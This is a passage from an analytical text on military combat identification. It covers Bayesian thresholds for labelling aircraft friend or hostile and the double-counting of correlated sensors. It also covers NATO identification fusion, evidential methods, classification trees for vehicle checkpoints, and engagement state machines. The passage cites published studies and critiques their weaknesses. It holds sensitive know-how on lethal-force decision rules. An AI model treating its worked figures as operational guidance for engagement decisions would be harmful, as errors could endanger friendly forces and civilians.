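Here P(reading | hostile) is the probability of that reading from a hostile aircraft. Moving the two reading probabilities to one side leaves a test on the likelihood ratio:

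likelihood ratio > [P(friend) / P(hostile)] × (*A* / *B*)

If 90 per cent of the aircraft are friends, the first factor on the right is 9. With Ralston's costs, *A* is nine times *B*, so the threshold is 9 × 9 = 81. At that threshold the posterior odds are 81/9 = 9, a probability of 0.90. This equals the earlier engagement threshold because the cost ratio is again 9, although *A* and *B* compare two neighbouring labels rather than shooting and holding.

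Only two of the 54 readings pass. In both, the aircraft gives no IFF reply, and both the observer and signature recognition identify a hostile type. The data link reports "hostile" in one (a ratio of 270) and no identification in the other (202.5). The next reading on the list has a ratio of 54 and fails. A hostile produces these two readings with probabilities of 0.027 and 0.101, and a friend with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0005. The system therefore labels 12.8 per cent of hostiles and 0.06 per cent of friends "hostile".

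The other three boundaries follow in the same way from the costs of neighbouring labels.

| Label | Likelihood ratio | Posterior if prior is 0.1 | Readings | Share of friends | Share of hostiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | Above 81 | Above 0.90 | 2 | 0.06% | 12.8% |
| Assume enemy | 6.3 to 81 | 0.41 to 0.90 | 12 | 4.4% | 64.7% |
| Evaluated | 1.8 to 6.3 | 0.17 to 0.41 | 7 | 2.4% | 6.5% |
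| Assume friend | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.09 to 0.17 | 3 | 4.9% | 7.3% |
| Friend | Below 0.9 | Below 0.09 | 30 | 88.3% | 8.7% |

*Thresholds and shares from Ralston's hypothetical example; posteriors and counts of readings calculated from them.*

Among 1,000 aircraft, about 13 hostiles and, on average, half a friend would receive the label "hostile". "Assume enemy" is much less reliable, since it would cover about 65 hostiles and 40 friends. A crew that treated it as permission to fire would shoot at six friends for every ten hostiles. The label "friend" applies once the probability that the aircraft is hostile falls to 0.09, barely below the prior of 0.10. An aircraft can therefore receive that label on evidence that makes it only slightly less suspect than average, and about nine of the 100 hostiles would receive it.

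### When almost every aircraft is friendly

Ralston also considers an area where 99 per cent of aircraft are friendly, as might happen after several days of successful attacks on the enemy's air force. The sensors and costs stay the same, so the ranking of the 54 readings does not change. With 99 friends for every hostile, the threshold rises to 99 × 9 = 891. The largest ratio the sensors can produce is 270, so no reading reaches the threshold.

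Even if an aircraft fails to reply and every other source indicates that it is hostile, the probability that it is an enemy is then only 0.73. With even prior odds, the same readings would give 0.996. With these sensors and losses, "hostile" never has the lowest expected loss when fewer than about one aircraft in 31 is an enemy. Ralston accepts that "never engage" can therefore be the right rule.

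His opposite case has equal numbers of friends and hostiles and a heavier penalty for calling a hostile a friend, so many more readings lead to "hostile". If the penalties behind the top boundary stay the same, its threshold falls to 9, and 11 readings pass it. Accepting them correctly identifies 56 per cent of hostiles but also labels 1.6 per cent of friends as hostile. This would be far too permissive in the area where 99 per cent of aircraft are friends.

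The prior is therefore as important as the sensors, and Ralston expects intelligence staff to estimate it for the specific time and place. If they estimate it only from aircraft outside the approved corridors, the crew starts from a higher prior but must not then multiply by another ratio for being outside a corridor, because that would count the same evidence twice.

### Adding three more sensors

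Better evidence can overcome a low prior. Ralston adds three more hypothetical sources: whether the aircraft obeys airspace procedures, where its track began, and whether anyone has seen it commit a hostile act. None is very reliable. The check on airspace procedures, for example, marks 20 per cent of friends as hostile, and 5 per cent of friends appear to commit a hostile act.

The seven sources together still do much better than four. At the point on the curve where half of all hostiles are labelled hostile, the four-sensor system also labels about 1 per cent of friends hostile, compared with about 0.2 per cent for the seven-sensor system. The largest likelihood ratio rises from 270 to 9,900, so some readings now pass the threshold of 891. By calculation from Ralston's tables, the seven-sensor system would correctly label about 12 per cent of hostiles even where 99 per cent of aircraft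 are friendly.

The new tables show why a reading's ratio matters more than its name. A track that seems to start in enemy territory has a ratio of 0.40/0.30, or 1.33. A track of unknown origin has a ratio of 0.55/0.30, or 1.83, so it is stronger evidence of an enemy. In this invented example, a crew that reacted to the word "hostile" and ignored "unknown" would give more weight to the weaker evidence.

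A commander might prefer to fix the error rates directly, for instance by allowing no more than 1 per cent of friends to be labelled "hostile" and no more than 1 per cent of hostiles to be labelled "friend". The system then gives no label to aircraft that fall between the two limits. With the original four sensors, half of all hostiles and more than a third of friends would be unlabelled. Ralston's own graph also shows that a system with weak sensors can keep errors rare only by often giving no label.

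### When two sources repeat the same evidence

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the sources are independent among friends and also among hostiles, so that within each group one reading does not make another more or less likely. Ralston considers this assumption reasonable for visual identification and IFF, because an observer's eyesight does not depend on the aircraft's transponder. He warns that it may fail for a data link, which can carry the results of earlier IFF queries, but he ignores this correlation in his example for simplicity.

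The earlier aircraft, with no IFF reply, a hostile visual report and a hostile signature, has a 0.88 probability of being hostile, and the crew holds fire. The crew then receives a data-link message that another unit has also queried the aircraft and received no reply. If the computer treats this as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by 2.25 again, the probability rises to 0.94, and the crew shoots.

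If the aircraft's transponder has failed, however, every unit that queries it will get no reply. A second non-reply then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 0.88. Counting it as new evidence raises the probability enough to change the decision from holding fire to shooting.

Repeated queries are not always worthless, since a reply can fail because of a brief interruption or the position of an antenna. The correct ratio for the second query takes the first into account:

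P(second silence | first silence, hostile) / P(second silence | first silence, friend)

Suppose, using invented values, that after one failure to reply, a hostile aircraft fails again with probability 0.95 and a friendly one with probability 0.80. The second failure then has a likelihood ratio of 1.19 instead of 2.25, and the probability that the aircraft is hostile rises only to about 0.899, just short of the threshold.

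The same problem could undo most of Ralston's result. Of the 12.8 per cent of hostiles that his system labels correctly, 10.1 percentage points come from the reading in which the data link has no identification. That missing identification contributes a factor of 3. If it only reflects another unit's failed IFF query, the factor disappears and the total ratio drops from 202.5 to 67.5, below the threshold of 81. If a "hostile" report on the link also just repeats the crew's own sighting, the ratio for the top reading drops to 67.5 as well, and the system labels nothing hostile.

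Sources can also be correlated without exchanging messages. Battle damage may silence a friend's transponder and force it out of its corridor. Suppose that one friend in ten is damaged, and that damaged friends never reply and nine in ten of them leave the corridor. Suppose also that, as in Ralston's tables, 40 per cent of all friends fail to reply and 20 per cent seem to break the airspace rules. If the two were independent, both would happen to 8 per cent of friends. Damage raises that figure to 12.7 per cent and lowers the combined likelihood ratio from 5.6 to 3.6. By assuming independence, the model overstates the evidence that a damaged friend is hostile, even though such a friend is one of the aircraft that most needs protection.

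### Where the probabilities come from

Ralston calls accurate sensor performance data the most critical part of the method and probably the hardest to obtain. Performance varies with range, altitude and angle of view, and nobody is likely to measure every combination. He suggests using an expert panel's judgement until trials produce better figures.

The result is most sensitive to the rare errors, because they appear in the denominator of the ratio. If observers and signature recognition both mistook friends for hostiles twice as often as in his tables, the two ratios that pass would drop to 67.5 and 50.6, and no aircraft would be labelled "hostile". Rare errors are also hard to measure. If signature recognition misread five out of 100 friendly aircraft in a trial, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 11 per cent.

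### NATO's standard for combining identification data

NATO has standardised a method of this kind, called the Identification Data Combining Process. In October 2000, Stroscher and Schneider's *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* described a prototype, based on the draft standard, that they had installed in a German air defence control centre. Both worked for IABG, a German company that had helped develop the standard. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* reported in 2018 that airborne, naval and ground-based systems already used the process.

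The software first attaches a sensor's report to a track. It then looks up the report in a matrix like Ralston's to get a row of probabilities, one for each kind of object that the sensor can distinguish. An IFF interrogator, for instance, can only distinguish aircraft with a working, compatible transponder from the rest. Another matrix therefore translates the row into categories that matter to the crew, such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces, each divided into civil and military.

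This extra step helps when the forces involved change. Suppose that 80 per cent of friends carry a working transponder and that such a transponder answers 75 per cent of queries. Friends then reply 60 per cent of the time, as in Ralston's table. If allies with incompatible equipment join and only 40 per cent of friends now carry one, friends reply only 30 per cent of the time. With hostiles unchanged, the likelihood ratio of a missing reply falls from 2.25 to 1.29. The analyst has changed one entry and left the description of the interrogator alone. (The transponder figures are invented.)

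Next the software multiplies the rows from all sources and applies the prior, called the force mix ratio in the standard. Finally, it uses a table of losses for every combination of label and true category to recommend the label with the lowest expected loss. Civil aircraft have their own columns, whereas Ralston counts neutrals as friends. Staff prepare different loss tables for different situations, so the recommended label can change when a crisis begins or an aircraft enters a ship's self-defence zone, even if the sensor evidence stays the same.

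The labels also differ from Ralston's. In the draft NATO definitions reproduced in *Fusion of Identification Information from ESM Sensors and Radars Using Dezert-Smarandache Theory* (2023), a "hostile" aircraft is one that belongs to opposing forces or threatens friendly forces, and an "assumed friend" is one thought to be friendly or neutral. "Hostile" may thus express a judgement about an aircraft's behaviour, while the probability in the decision tree concerns only which side the aircraft belongs to.

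Bodenmüller explains that military data links such as Link 16 normally pass on only the final label, whereas the NATO process allows units to exchange the rows of probabilities. Exchanging the rows prevents units from counting the prior twice. If one unit has only the missing IFF reply and another only the hostile visual report, they move from a prior of 0.1 to probabilities of 0.20 and 0.36 respectively. Multiplying their final odds would give a probability of 0.12, lower than either, because both already allow for the large number of friends. Multiplying the likelihood ratios and applying the prior once gives the correct probability of 0.56.

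Correlated sources remain a problem even when units share the rows. In the process Bodenmüller describes, the software multiplies results from several sensors of the same type, including those received from other units, so two failed IFF queries of the same aircraft would count as independent evidence. The 2009 edition of NATO's standard *Identification Data Combining Process*, since superseded, has a chapter on options for handling dependencies.

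The software also checks for conflicts, for example when one source makes a category very likely and another makes it very unlikely. Multiplication alone would hide such conflicts. In Ralston's tables, the ratio is 15 for an aircraft that replies to IFF but is identified as hostile by both the observer and signature recognition, with no identification from the link. The ratio is 9.8 for an aircraft that gives no IFF reply and that only the link identifies as hostile. Both receive the label "assume enemy", but in the first case someone should check whether the reports belong to the same aircraft.

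Stroscher and Schneider report that imprecise priors caused no serious problem when the sensors were well understood, and that the software reliably detected conflicting evidence. They give no figures for either claim. They also found that live data differed from what the specifications suggested, so the software needed long periods of testing and adjustment. Their experience supports Ralston's concern about the performance matrices but does little to show how accurate the system was.

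A probability of 0.88 that an aircraft is hostile might rest on sensors tested in thousands of flights or on an expert's guess, and the number alone does not show which. Krüger and Kratzke (2009), in *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification*, argue that operators need to know how reliable the result is before they act on it.

### Evidential methods

Dempster–Shafer theory, the best-known alternative to Bayesian fusion, represents missing knowledge separately from support for each possibility. Each source distributes one unit of belief, or "mass", which it can assign to single possibilities or to sets of them. Mass on the set "friend or hostile" represents evidence that does not distinguish between the two. The belief in "hostile" is the mass on that possibility alone, while its plausibility also includes the mass on every set that contains it.

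In an invented example, a missing IFF reply assigns a mass of 0.3 to "hostile" and 0.7 to "either", and a visual report assigns 0.6 to "hostile", 0.1 to "friend" and 0.3 to "either". Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two sets have in common. This gives 0.69 to "hostile", 0.07 to "friend" and 0.21 to "either". The remaining 0.03 comes from pairing "hostile" with "friend", which have nothing in common, so the rule discards it and scales up the other masses to total 1. The belief in "hostile" is then 0.71 and its plausibility is 0.93.

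*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) presents the method's lack of a prior as an advantage. Evidential methods can postpone the choice of a prior, but a crew still needs one to decide whether to shoot, because it has to compare a single probability with a threshold. The usual conversion to a probability divides the mass on "either" equally between friend and hostile. This gives 0.82 in the example, but it ignores the fact that there are nine friends for every hostile in the area. If the crew adds that information as another source, with 0.1 on "hostile" and 0.9 on "friend", the result falls to 0.26.

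They also need independent evidence. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) describes software called Horizon that uses Dempster's rule to combine independent bodies of evidence. If a network reports the same missing IFF reply three times and the software treats each copy as new, the belief in "hostile" rises from 0.3 to 0.51 and then 0.66. Horizon can also discount a source that its users trust less by moving some of its mass to "either", which would slow the rise but not stop it.

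Dempster's rule can also give implausible results when sources conflict strongly. Suppose one source assigns 0.99 to "friend" and 0.01 to "airliner", while another assigns 0.99 to "hostile" and 0.01 to "airliner". Dempster's rule gives "airliner" a belief of 1 because it is the only possibility the sources share, even though each assigned it only 0.01. Bayes' rule would do the same if each source gave zero probability to the identity that the other gave 0.99. In both methods, the problem arises partly because a source rules out a possibility completely.

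Yager's rule moves all the conflicting mass to "unknown", which is cautious but may leave the crew with little to act on. *Fusion of Identification Information from ESM Sensors and Radars Using Dezert-Smarandache Theory* tests rules that return it to the conflicting possibilities in proportion to their support. The tests use simulated scenarios and combine radar and IFF with receivers that pick up an aircraft's own transmissions. The paper treats six labels, including "friend", "assumed friend" and "unknown", as mutually exclusive hypotheses. This is awkward because "unknown" describes what the crew has established rather than what the aircraft is.

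Bhutia and colleagues propose a new rule that moves conflicting mass to small groups of easily confused types, such as "bomber or airliner". They simulated 500 flights of 20 seconds for each of eight aircraft and missile types, and trained three classifiers on features such as speed, altitude, turn rate and radar reflection. The best single classifier was right 81 per cent of the time. Combining all three over time raised this to 85 per cent with Dempster's rule and 88 per cent with the new rule.

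The scoring counts "bomber or airliner" as correct if the aircraft is either one. Such an answer may be better than a wrong one, but it doesn't tell a crew which of the two the aircraft is, which is what they most need to know. The simulation also gives bombers and airliners the same speed range of 75 to 105 metres per second, well below the cruising speed of a jet airliner, so the test gives little indication of how often the method would confuse them in normal flight.

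The same researchers report 93 per cent accuracy in predicting whether an aircraft's intent is hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. Their simulated attackers point towards the observing aircraft and close in on it, and the software predicts intent from this same behaviour and the likely type of aircraft. High accuracy on such data does not show that the software can recognise intent, since a friendly or civil aircraft may also fly straight towards the observer. Bhutia and colleagues note that the field has no common public dataset, so researchers usually test their methods on their own simulations and cannot compare the methods directly.

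## Fixed rules and learned classification trees

Fusion software weighs every report before it recommends a label. A crew without such software, or without time to consult every source, needs a simpler method, which commanders have often expressed as a rule in words. Ralston quotes one: engage only if the observer or signature recognition reports a hostile type, and neither IFF nor the data link reports a friend. A crew can apply this rule by asking four questions.

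| Step | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the aircraft reply to IFF? | Not hostile | Go to 2 |
| 2 | Does the data link report a friend? | Not hostile | Go to 3 |
| 3 | Does the observer report a hostile type? | Hostile | Go to 4 |
| 4 | Does signature recognition report a hostile type? | Hostile | Not hostile |

The four questions form a classification tree, in which every path ends in a label. Statisticians often call this a "decision tree", but Keller and Katsikopoulos (2016), in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, distinguish it from the decision trees used in decision analysis. The classification tree contains no probabilities or costs. If "hostile" means that the crew may fire, whoever wrote the questions has already decided how much risk to friendly forces is acceptable.

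### One cue at a time

Psychologists call a tree like this one fast-and-frugal. Each question concerns one cue, a piece of evidence with two possible values. At least one answer to every question ends the process. In other classification trees, both answers may lead to further questions.

The early exits save time. With Ralston's hypothetical sensor values and nine friends for every hostile, the crew would consult fewer than two of the four sources per aircraft on average, because 60 per cent of friends reply to IFF and leave the tree at once. However, later evidence cannot overturn an early exit. An aircraft that replies to IFF is classified as "not hostile" even if the observer and signature recognition would both have indicated a hostile type.

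The order of the questions therefore matters. In its current order, the tree labels 55.6 per cent of hostiles and 1.7 per cent of friends "hostile". If the crew asked the observer first and kept the other questions in order, those shares would rise to 62.8 and 10.5 per cent. If the observer mistook a friend for an enemy, the crew would label it hostile without checking IFF. This is a poor trade-off, since the best use of the same four sensors can catch 77.5 per cent of hostiles while mislabelling only 4.5 per cent of friends.

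The exits also affect the tree's accuracy. Suppose the steps stay in the same order, but "no" at step 3 now ends in "not hostile" and "yes" leads to step 4. Both the observer and signature recognition must then indicate that an aircraft is hostile, whereas before either was enough. With this change, the tree catches only 12.8 per cent of hostiles but mislabels just 0.06 per cent of friends.

Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel (2014) explain in *Tying up loose ends* that the cues and their order determine how well a tree can separate the two groups, while the exits determine how it trades misses against false alarms. Four cues in a fixed order allow eight possible sets of exits, since either answer can end the process at each of the first three questions. A headquarters can work out the error rates of all eight in advance and issue the tree that suits its priorities, so the crew only has to learn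 the questions.

### A good rule in the wrong place

The quoted rule, though only one sentence long, does almost as well as a ranking of all 54 joint readings. A hostile aircraft looks hostile to the observer or to signature recognition with probability 0.65, fails to reply to IFF with probability 0.9 and is not reported as a friend on the link with probability 0.95. Multiplying these gives the 55.6 per cent of hostiles that the rule catches. The corresponding probabilities for a friend are 0.145, 0.4 and 0.3, so the rule mislabels 1.74 per cent of friends. The nearest rule on Ralston's best possible curve catches 55.9 per cent of hostiles and mislabels 1.6 per cent of friends.

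The rule can still be the wrong one to follow. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 aircraft are hostile, that destroying a friend is nine times as bad as letting a hostile through, and that the crew fires at every aircraft labelled "hostile". Suppose also that every missile kills and that using one carries no penalty. On average the crew destroys about 56 hostiles and 16 friends. If each hostile let through counts as one unit of loss, the 44 surviving hostiles add 44 units and the destroyed friends about 141, for a total of 185, or 0.185 per aircraft. A crew that never fired would lose only 0.100 per aircraft, because all 100 hostiles would get through.

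| Share of aircraft that are hostile | Observer *or* signature | Observer *and* signature | Never fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **0.300** | 0.439 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.185 | **0.092** | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.159 | 0.014 | **0.010** |

*Expected cost per aircraft, calculated from Ralston's hypothetical sensor values. One unit is the cost of letting one hostile through. Bold marks the lowest cost in each row.*

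Each of the three rules has the lowest cost at a different proportion of hostile aircraft. When half the aircraft are hostile, the "or" version comes close to the best achievable cost of 0.293, but it beats never firing only if more than about 22 per cent are hostile. When one aircraft in ten is hostile, the "and" version is the least-cost rule because it accepts exactly the two joint readings that passed Ralston's threshold of 81. When one in a hundred is hostile, never firing has a lower cost than even the "and" version.

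The wording of the "or" rule shows none of this. A staff officer who checked the rule against test data would find that it separated friends from hostiles about as well as the sensors allow, and might approve it for an area where it would be worse than having no missiles. Whether the rule is suitable also depends on how bad each error is. With one aircraft in ten hostile, it is better than never firing only if destroying a friend is less than about 3.5 times as bad as letting a hostile through. A written rule therefore needs a statement of where and when it applies, and someone has to replace it when the mix of aircraft changes.

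### A tree for vehicle checkpoints

Some of the most detailed work on building such a tree for a real force concerns vehicles rather than aircraft. NATO soldiers in Afghanistan had to judge within seconds whether an approaching vehicle carried a suicide attacker. Their instructions listed steps from shouted warnings to destroying the vehicle, but gave almost no guidance on when to escalate.

Keller and Katsikopoulos coded 1,060 military reports of such incidents from 2004 to 2009, which WikiLeaks had published. In 1,053 of them the people in the vehicle were not hostile, and soldiers killed or injured 204 civilians. The other seven reports describe suicide attacks, and the soldiers stopped none of them.

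The soldiers had in effect been using a tree with one question, which was whether the vehicle slowed down, stopped or moved aside when signalled. They stopped escalating whenever it did, and almost always used more force when it did not. Failure to stop, like failure to reply to IFF, does not prove hostility, since a driver may not see or understand the signal. The reports can't show how well the question worked overall, because soldiers wrote one only after going beyond the first warning. The reports therefore leave out civilians who stopped at the first warning and any attackers whom the soldiers' presence deterred.

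A computer could not have learned a better tree from these reports. A tree trained only on the 1,053 harmless incidents would classify every vehicle as harmless. The seven reports of attacks contain only one usable cue, the number of people in the vehicle, so adding them would produce a tree that classifies every lone driver as an attacker. Keller and Katsikopoulos therefore built their tree from expert knowledge and an analysis of the soldiers' task.

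Keller and colleagues set out a three-phase method for doing this and illustrated it with the checkpoint. They first listed the available cues and actions from documents, exercises and interviews with five German army instructors. The instructors advised using no more than three cues in the time available. The researchers chose the number of occupants, the speed and "other threat information", a catch-all for rare signs such as visible weapons. They put occupants first because no attack was known to have involved a car with more than one person in it, and the instructors estimated that 80 per cent of cars had several. They also estimated how often each action worked, using the reports for most actions and experts' estimates for waving and shouting, on which the reports held no data.

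In the second phase, they attached a sequence of actions to each exit, from waving to a lethal shot, and tried about 187,000 combinations on 200,000 simulated vehicles. In the third phase, they kept the combinations that hit the most attackers, narrowed these to the ones that harmed the fewest civilians, and then to the ones that let the fewest vehicles drive through.

In the selected tree, a car with several occupants gets two signals, then a warning shot, then a disabling shot, but the sequence ends as soon as the car complies. A lone driver who approaches slowly gets one signal and a warning shot before any shot at the car. A lone driver who approaches fast gets a disabling shot at once and then a lethal one. The third cue was unnecessary because the best actions were the same whatever its value.

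In the simulation, this tree hit about 80 per cent of attackers and harmed about 2 per cent of civilians. A version that only assigned labels had seemed to do better against attackers because it counted every vehicle labelled hostile as stopped. In the reports, lethal shots killed or injured someone only 72 per cent of the time. A disabling shot followed by a lethal one has a combined chance of only 80 per cent, and better classification cannot raise that figure.

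The inputs were much weaker than the size of the simulation suggests. The instructors had served in Kosovo, not Afghanistan, and their estimates imply that about 2 per cent of vehicles were suicide attackers. Only seven of the 1,060 reported incidents were attacks, and the reports exclude most harmless traffic. At the instructors' rate, soldiers using the tree on 10,000 vehicles would hit about 168 attackers and harm 196 civilians. At a hypothetical rate of one attacker in 10,000, they would harm 200 civilians and have a four-in-five chance of hitting the attacker. Keller and colleagues present the example as a tutorial and do not recommend using this tree.

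### Rules that rank threats

Other written rules set the order in which the crew should deal with enemies. Roux and van Vuuren (2008), in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, describe software that takes aircraft already identified as enemy and ranks them by the danger they pose to each defended asset. They divide an attack into an approach, a manoeuvre, an attack phase (steadying, aiming and releasing the weapon) and a getaway. Recognising the phase would show how soon a bomb might fall. But they warn that data on enemy manoeuvres are nearly impossible to obtain, so their design starts with simple rules and adds more complex models only as reliable data become available.

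Das (2019), in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, writes threat rules in if-then form. Under one rule, the threat is high if an aircraft is close, fast, low, at a high angle of attack, very lethal and on a strike mission. The labels are fuzzy, so an aircraft at an intermediate range can count as partly "close" and partly "medium", and several rules can apply to it to different degrees. The inputs allow 1,215 combinations. Das writes rules for the clearest cases from intuition and expert advice, tunes them in simulation and has the software interpolate the rest.

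A threat score estimates how much harm an aircraft could do, not how likely it is to be hostile. In the decision tree it therefore belongs with *C_H*, the cost of letting a hostile through, and not with *p*. A damaged friendly fighter returning low and fast towards its own airfield would score highly, so a crew that used the score for identification could mistake it for a hostile. Das's rules also take the aircraft's mission as an input, and a crew can hardly know that an aircraft is on a strike mission before knowing whose side it is on. In his system an aircraft that gives the wrong identification code becomes "suspect", which leads to closer tracking.

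Das reports that his software gave higher priority to a fast fighter nearby than to a slow missile far away. This result shows that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules match what real attackers do.

### Learning a tree from examples

A learning program can write the questions if it has enough examples with known labels. It tries many possible questions, such as whether the speed exceeds 200 metres per second, and keeps the one that best separates the labels. It then repeats the search within each branch until nearly all the examples there share a label or there are too few to divide. Boosted trees are many small trees added together, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones.

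Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021) applied boosted trees to fighter combat in *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*. They used a Brazilian Air Force system to simulate 3,729 twelve-minute encounters between two pairs of fighters, from which they extracted 10,316 engagements. Their model uses 17 inputs, such as distance, relative altitude and missile range, to predict how well an engagement will go. The prediction could help a pilot decide whether to attack.

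The model accounts for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in a score that runs from 0 to 1, with a typical error of 0.05. Experts weighted the score 0.2 for missiles left, 0.4 for staying near the patrol point and 0.4 for keeping enemies away from it. The score has no term for shooting down a friend, because every target in the simulation is an enemy. The model therefore predicts the consequences of attacking a target that has already been identified as an enemy.

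The classifier that Bhutia and colleagues published in July 2026 comes closer to identification. It is also for air-to-air combat, and its final stage is a learned tree that labels another aircraft's intent as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. Three geometric rules supply half of the tree's inputs:

- The distance between the two aircraft is shrinking.
- The other aircraft is pointing towards the observer, within an angle that depends on their relative position.
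- If the other aircraft is behind the observer, their headings differ by less than 90 degrees.

For each second of flight, the tree receives the share of that second in which each rule held. It also receives three numbers that measure how strongly the aircraft's probable type belongs to the low, medium and high threat groups. Fighters and bombers, for example, are in the high group, and airliners are in the low one.

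The researchers also used these three rules to mark each stretch of simulated flight as attacking or not, so the tree's 93 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that it can recognise intent. The definitions of the labels also overlap, since an attacking military helicopter meets the conditions for both "hostile" and "suspicious". Combining results over time did not change the tree's accuracy, although Bhutia and colleagues report that it increased confidence in the correct predictions.

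More importantly for the risk of fratricide, the simulation gives each aircraft a type but not a side. A friendly fighter that joins the observer from behind closes the distance, points towards the observer and flies in roughly the same direction. It therefore satisfies all three rules and falls in the high-threat group, which the researchers define as hostile. More training on these labels would not help the tree recognise the fighter as friendly.

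Overall accuracy is also a poor target for learning when some errors are worse than others. In an area where 99 per cent of aircraft are friendly, a tree that classified every aircraft as friendly would be 99 per cent accurate. A developer can give some errors more weight during training, but must then choose the same cost ratio and prior that a decision tree requires.

### Readable rules and unfamiliar aircraft

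A crew can memorise four questions and see which answer produced a label. After an accident, investigators can find the step that failed and ask who put it there. Patriot's software also applies written criteria to classify tracks. A boosted model is much harder to inspect because it adds up the outputs of many trees. Dantas and colleagues tried versions with up to 5,000 trees. The intent tree of Bhutia and colleagues has only six inputs, but three of them depend on a separate stage that combines two neural networks with another statistical classifier. A person could follow the tree's questions and still be unable to tell why the software classified the aircraft as a bomber.

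That software is fast enough, since it needs about a hundredth of a second for each second of flight. But a readable tree has a disadvantage in war, because the enemy may learn its questions too. If soldiers treat cars with several occupants more gently, an attacker can bring a passenger. A more complex classifier is harder for an outsider to work out, though an enemy who knows that it looks for a closing nose-on approach can try to avoid one. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not model deception.

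Simple trees also lose less accuracy when training data are scarce. Keller and Katsikopoulos review a comparison on 30 data sets, many of them medical. With the largest training sets, the best standard statistical method classified 82 per cent of new cases correctly and the best fast-and-frugal tree 78 per cent. With the smallest, the figures were 76 and 75 per cent. A method with many adjustable parameters can fit chance features of a small sample that do not recur in new cases. The comparison supports using simple trees where a force has few recorded encounters, but it does not show how well either method would classify an aircraft unlike any in the training data, because the new cases always came from the same data set as the training cases.

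Every path through a classification tree ends in a label, so a learned tree labels every input, however unusual. The type classifier of Bhutia and colleagues can be uncertain among its eight types, but it has no category for an aircraft that is none of them. It could also misclassify an ordinary airliner, because the simulated airliners fly so slowly. A real one might cruise at 240 metres per second and 35,000 feet, and the only simulated types that reach both that speed and that height are fighters and air-to-air missiles. The classifier might still identify the airliner correctly from its radar reflection, despite the misleading speed and height.

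The researchers tested the software on corrupted data. At a moderate noise level, accuracy fell from 87 to 84 per cent for type and from 93 to 83 per cent for intent. The test covered only random errors in the measurements of familiar aircraft, so it does not show how well the software would classify an unfamiliar aircraft from accurate measurements.

The four-question rule labels an unfamiliar aircraft "not hostile" unless the observer or signature recognition mistakes it for a hostile type. An enemy with a new aircraft could exploit that default, and a commander who feared this could reverse it by changing the rule's last exit. In a learned tree, the label for an unfamiliar aircraft depends on where the program placed its dividing lines, so perhaps nobody chose it.

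## Waiting, looking again and revising the identification

The basic decision tree allows only one choice, but a crew that holds fire can often look again and shoot later. In the meantime, the aircraft may disappear behind a hill and return, or come close enough for the crew to see that the first identification was wrong.

An analyst can add these possibilities by drawing more nodes, but the tree soon becomes too large to use. If an observer can give one of three reports at each look, ten looks produce 59,049 possible sequences. A more compact method is to list the situations a crew can be in and the rules for moving between them.

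### Search, decide, engage

*Air Defense Engagement Sequence Evaluation* (Wallen, 1984) does this for a short-range air defence unit. It uses a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state according to fixed rules. Wallen, a major in a joint test programme at Fort Bliss, Texas, wanted a basis for computer simulations.

The machine has three states. In "search", the crew scans the sky. In "engagement decision", it has detected an aircraft and is deciding whether to attack. In "engagement", it tracks the target, fires and judges the result. The next state depends on whether the crew can still detect the aircraft, whether it believes the aircraft is friendly, unknown or hostile, and whether it has killed the target. These factors give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, which reduce to five cases because losing sight of the aircraft always returns the crew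 to search and Wallen rules out some of the other combinations.

| Current state | Aircraft out of view | Unknown | Friend | Hostile, not killed | Hostile, killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Search | Decision | – | – | – |
| Decision | Search | Decision | Search | Engagement | – |
| Engagement | Search | Decision | Search | Engagement | Search |

*Wallen's transitions under weapons tight. Dashes mark combinations that he rules out.*

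While an aircraft is unknown, the crew stays in the decision state and keeps evaluating it until an IFF reply shows that it is friendly, its appearance or actions show that it is hostile, or it disappears from view. This loop has no time limit. Wallen leaves out range because it would only give the crew another way back to search. A bomber could therefore remain unknown until it had flown past. The crew would then start searching again even if the bomber had dropped its bombs, because the model does not represent bombing.

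In the bottom row, a crew can change its mind after firing. It returns to search if it recognises a friend, or to the decision if it becomes unsure. Either change prevents further shots, but a missile may already be in flight.

Wallen rules out the combination of "friend" and "killed" because crews engage only aircraft they believe to be hostile. But a crew could recognise its target as a friend while the missile was in flight, and the missile could still hit. By then the model would have returned the crew to search, so it would miss the kill. To count such a kill, a simulation has to track the missile separately from the crew.

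The weapon control status changes some of the transitions. Under weapons free, an unknown aircraft moves the crew from the decision state to engagement instead of keeping it there, so the crew may spend very little time deciding. A crew that begins to doubt its "hostile" label also keeps firing, because it may fire on unknowns. Under weapons hold, a hostile aircraft keeps the crew in the decision state until the aircraft attacks. Once the crew has opened fire, it continues even if the attack has ended, to stop the aircraft from coming back. Wallen remarks that short-range units often become "revenge weapons" in this way.

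### Why the machine uses perceived identity

The transitions depend on what the crew believes about the aircraft, and that belief may be wrong. The test programme's two main measures were the percentages of friendly and of hostile aircraft killed. If the machine used true identities, crews in the model would never fire on a friend, and the friendly percentage would always be zero. A decision tree has the same fault if the friend-or-enemy fork comes before the decision.

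A simulation based on the machine must therefore keep two labels for each aircraft, its true identity and the crew's current belief about it. When the crew shoots down an aircraft it believes is hostile, the simulation checks the true identity to see whether the aircraft was a friend.

The machine leaves out how the crew reaches its belief. Wallen tried to specify this in tables that combine early warning from the command network, compliance with airspace rules, visual identification and IFF. Crews that must use both sight and IFF face 192 combinations, and he could give a decision for only 17. In the rest, some of the evidence is missing or contradictory. For several kinds of conflict, he leaves open whether the crew should wait for the missing evidence. He recommended studying doctrine and testing what gunners actually do, but the paper reports no results from either.

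### Identities carried over from an earlier sighting

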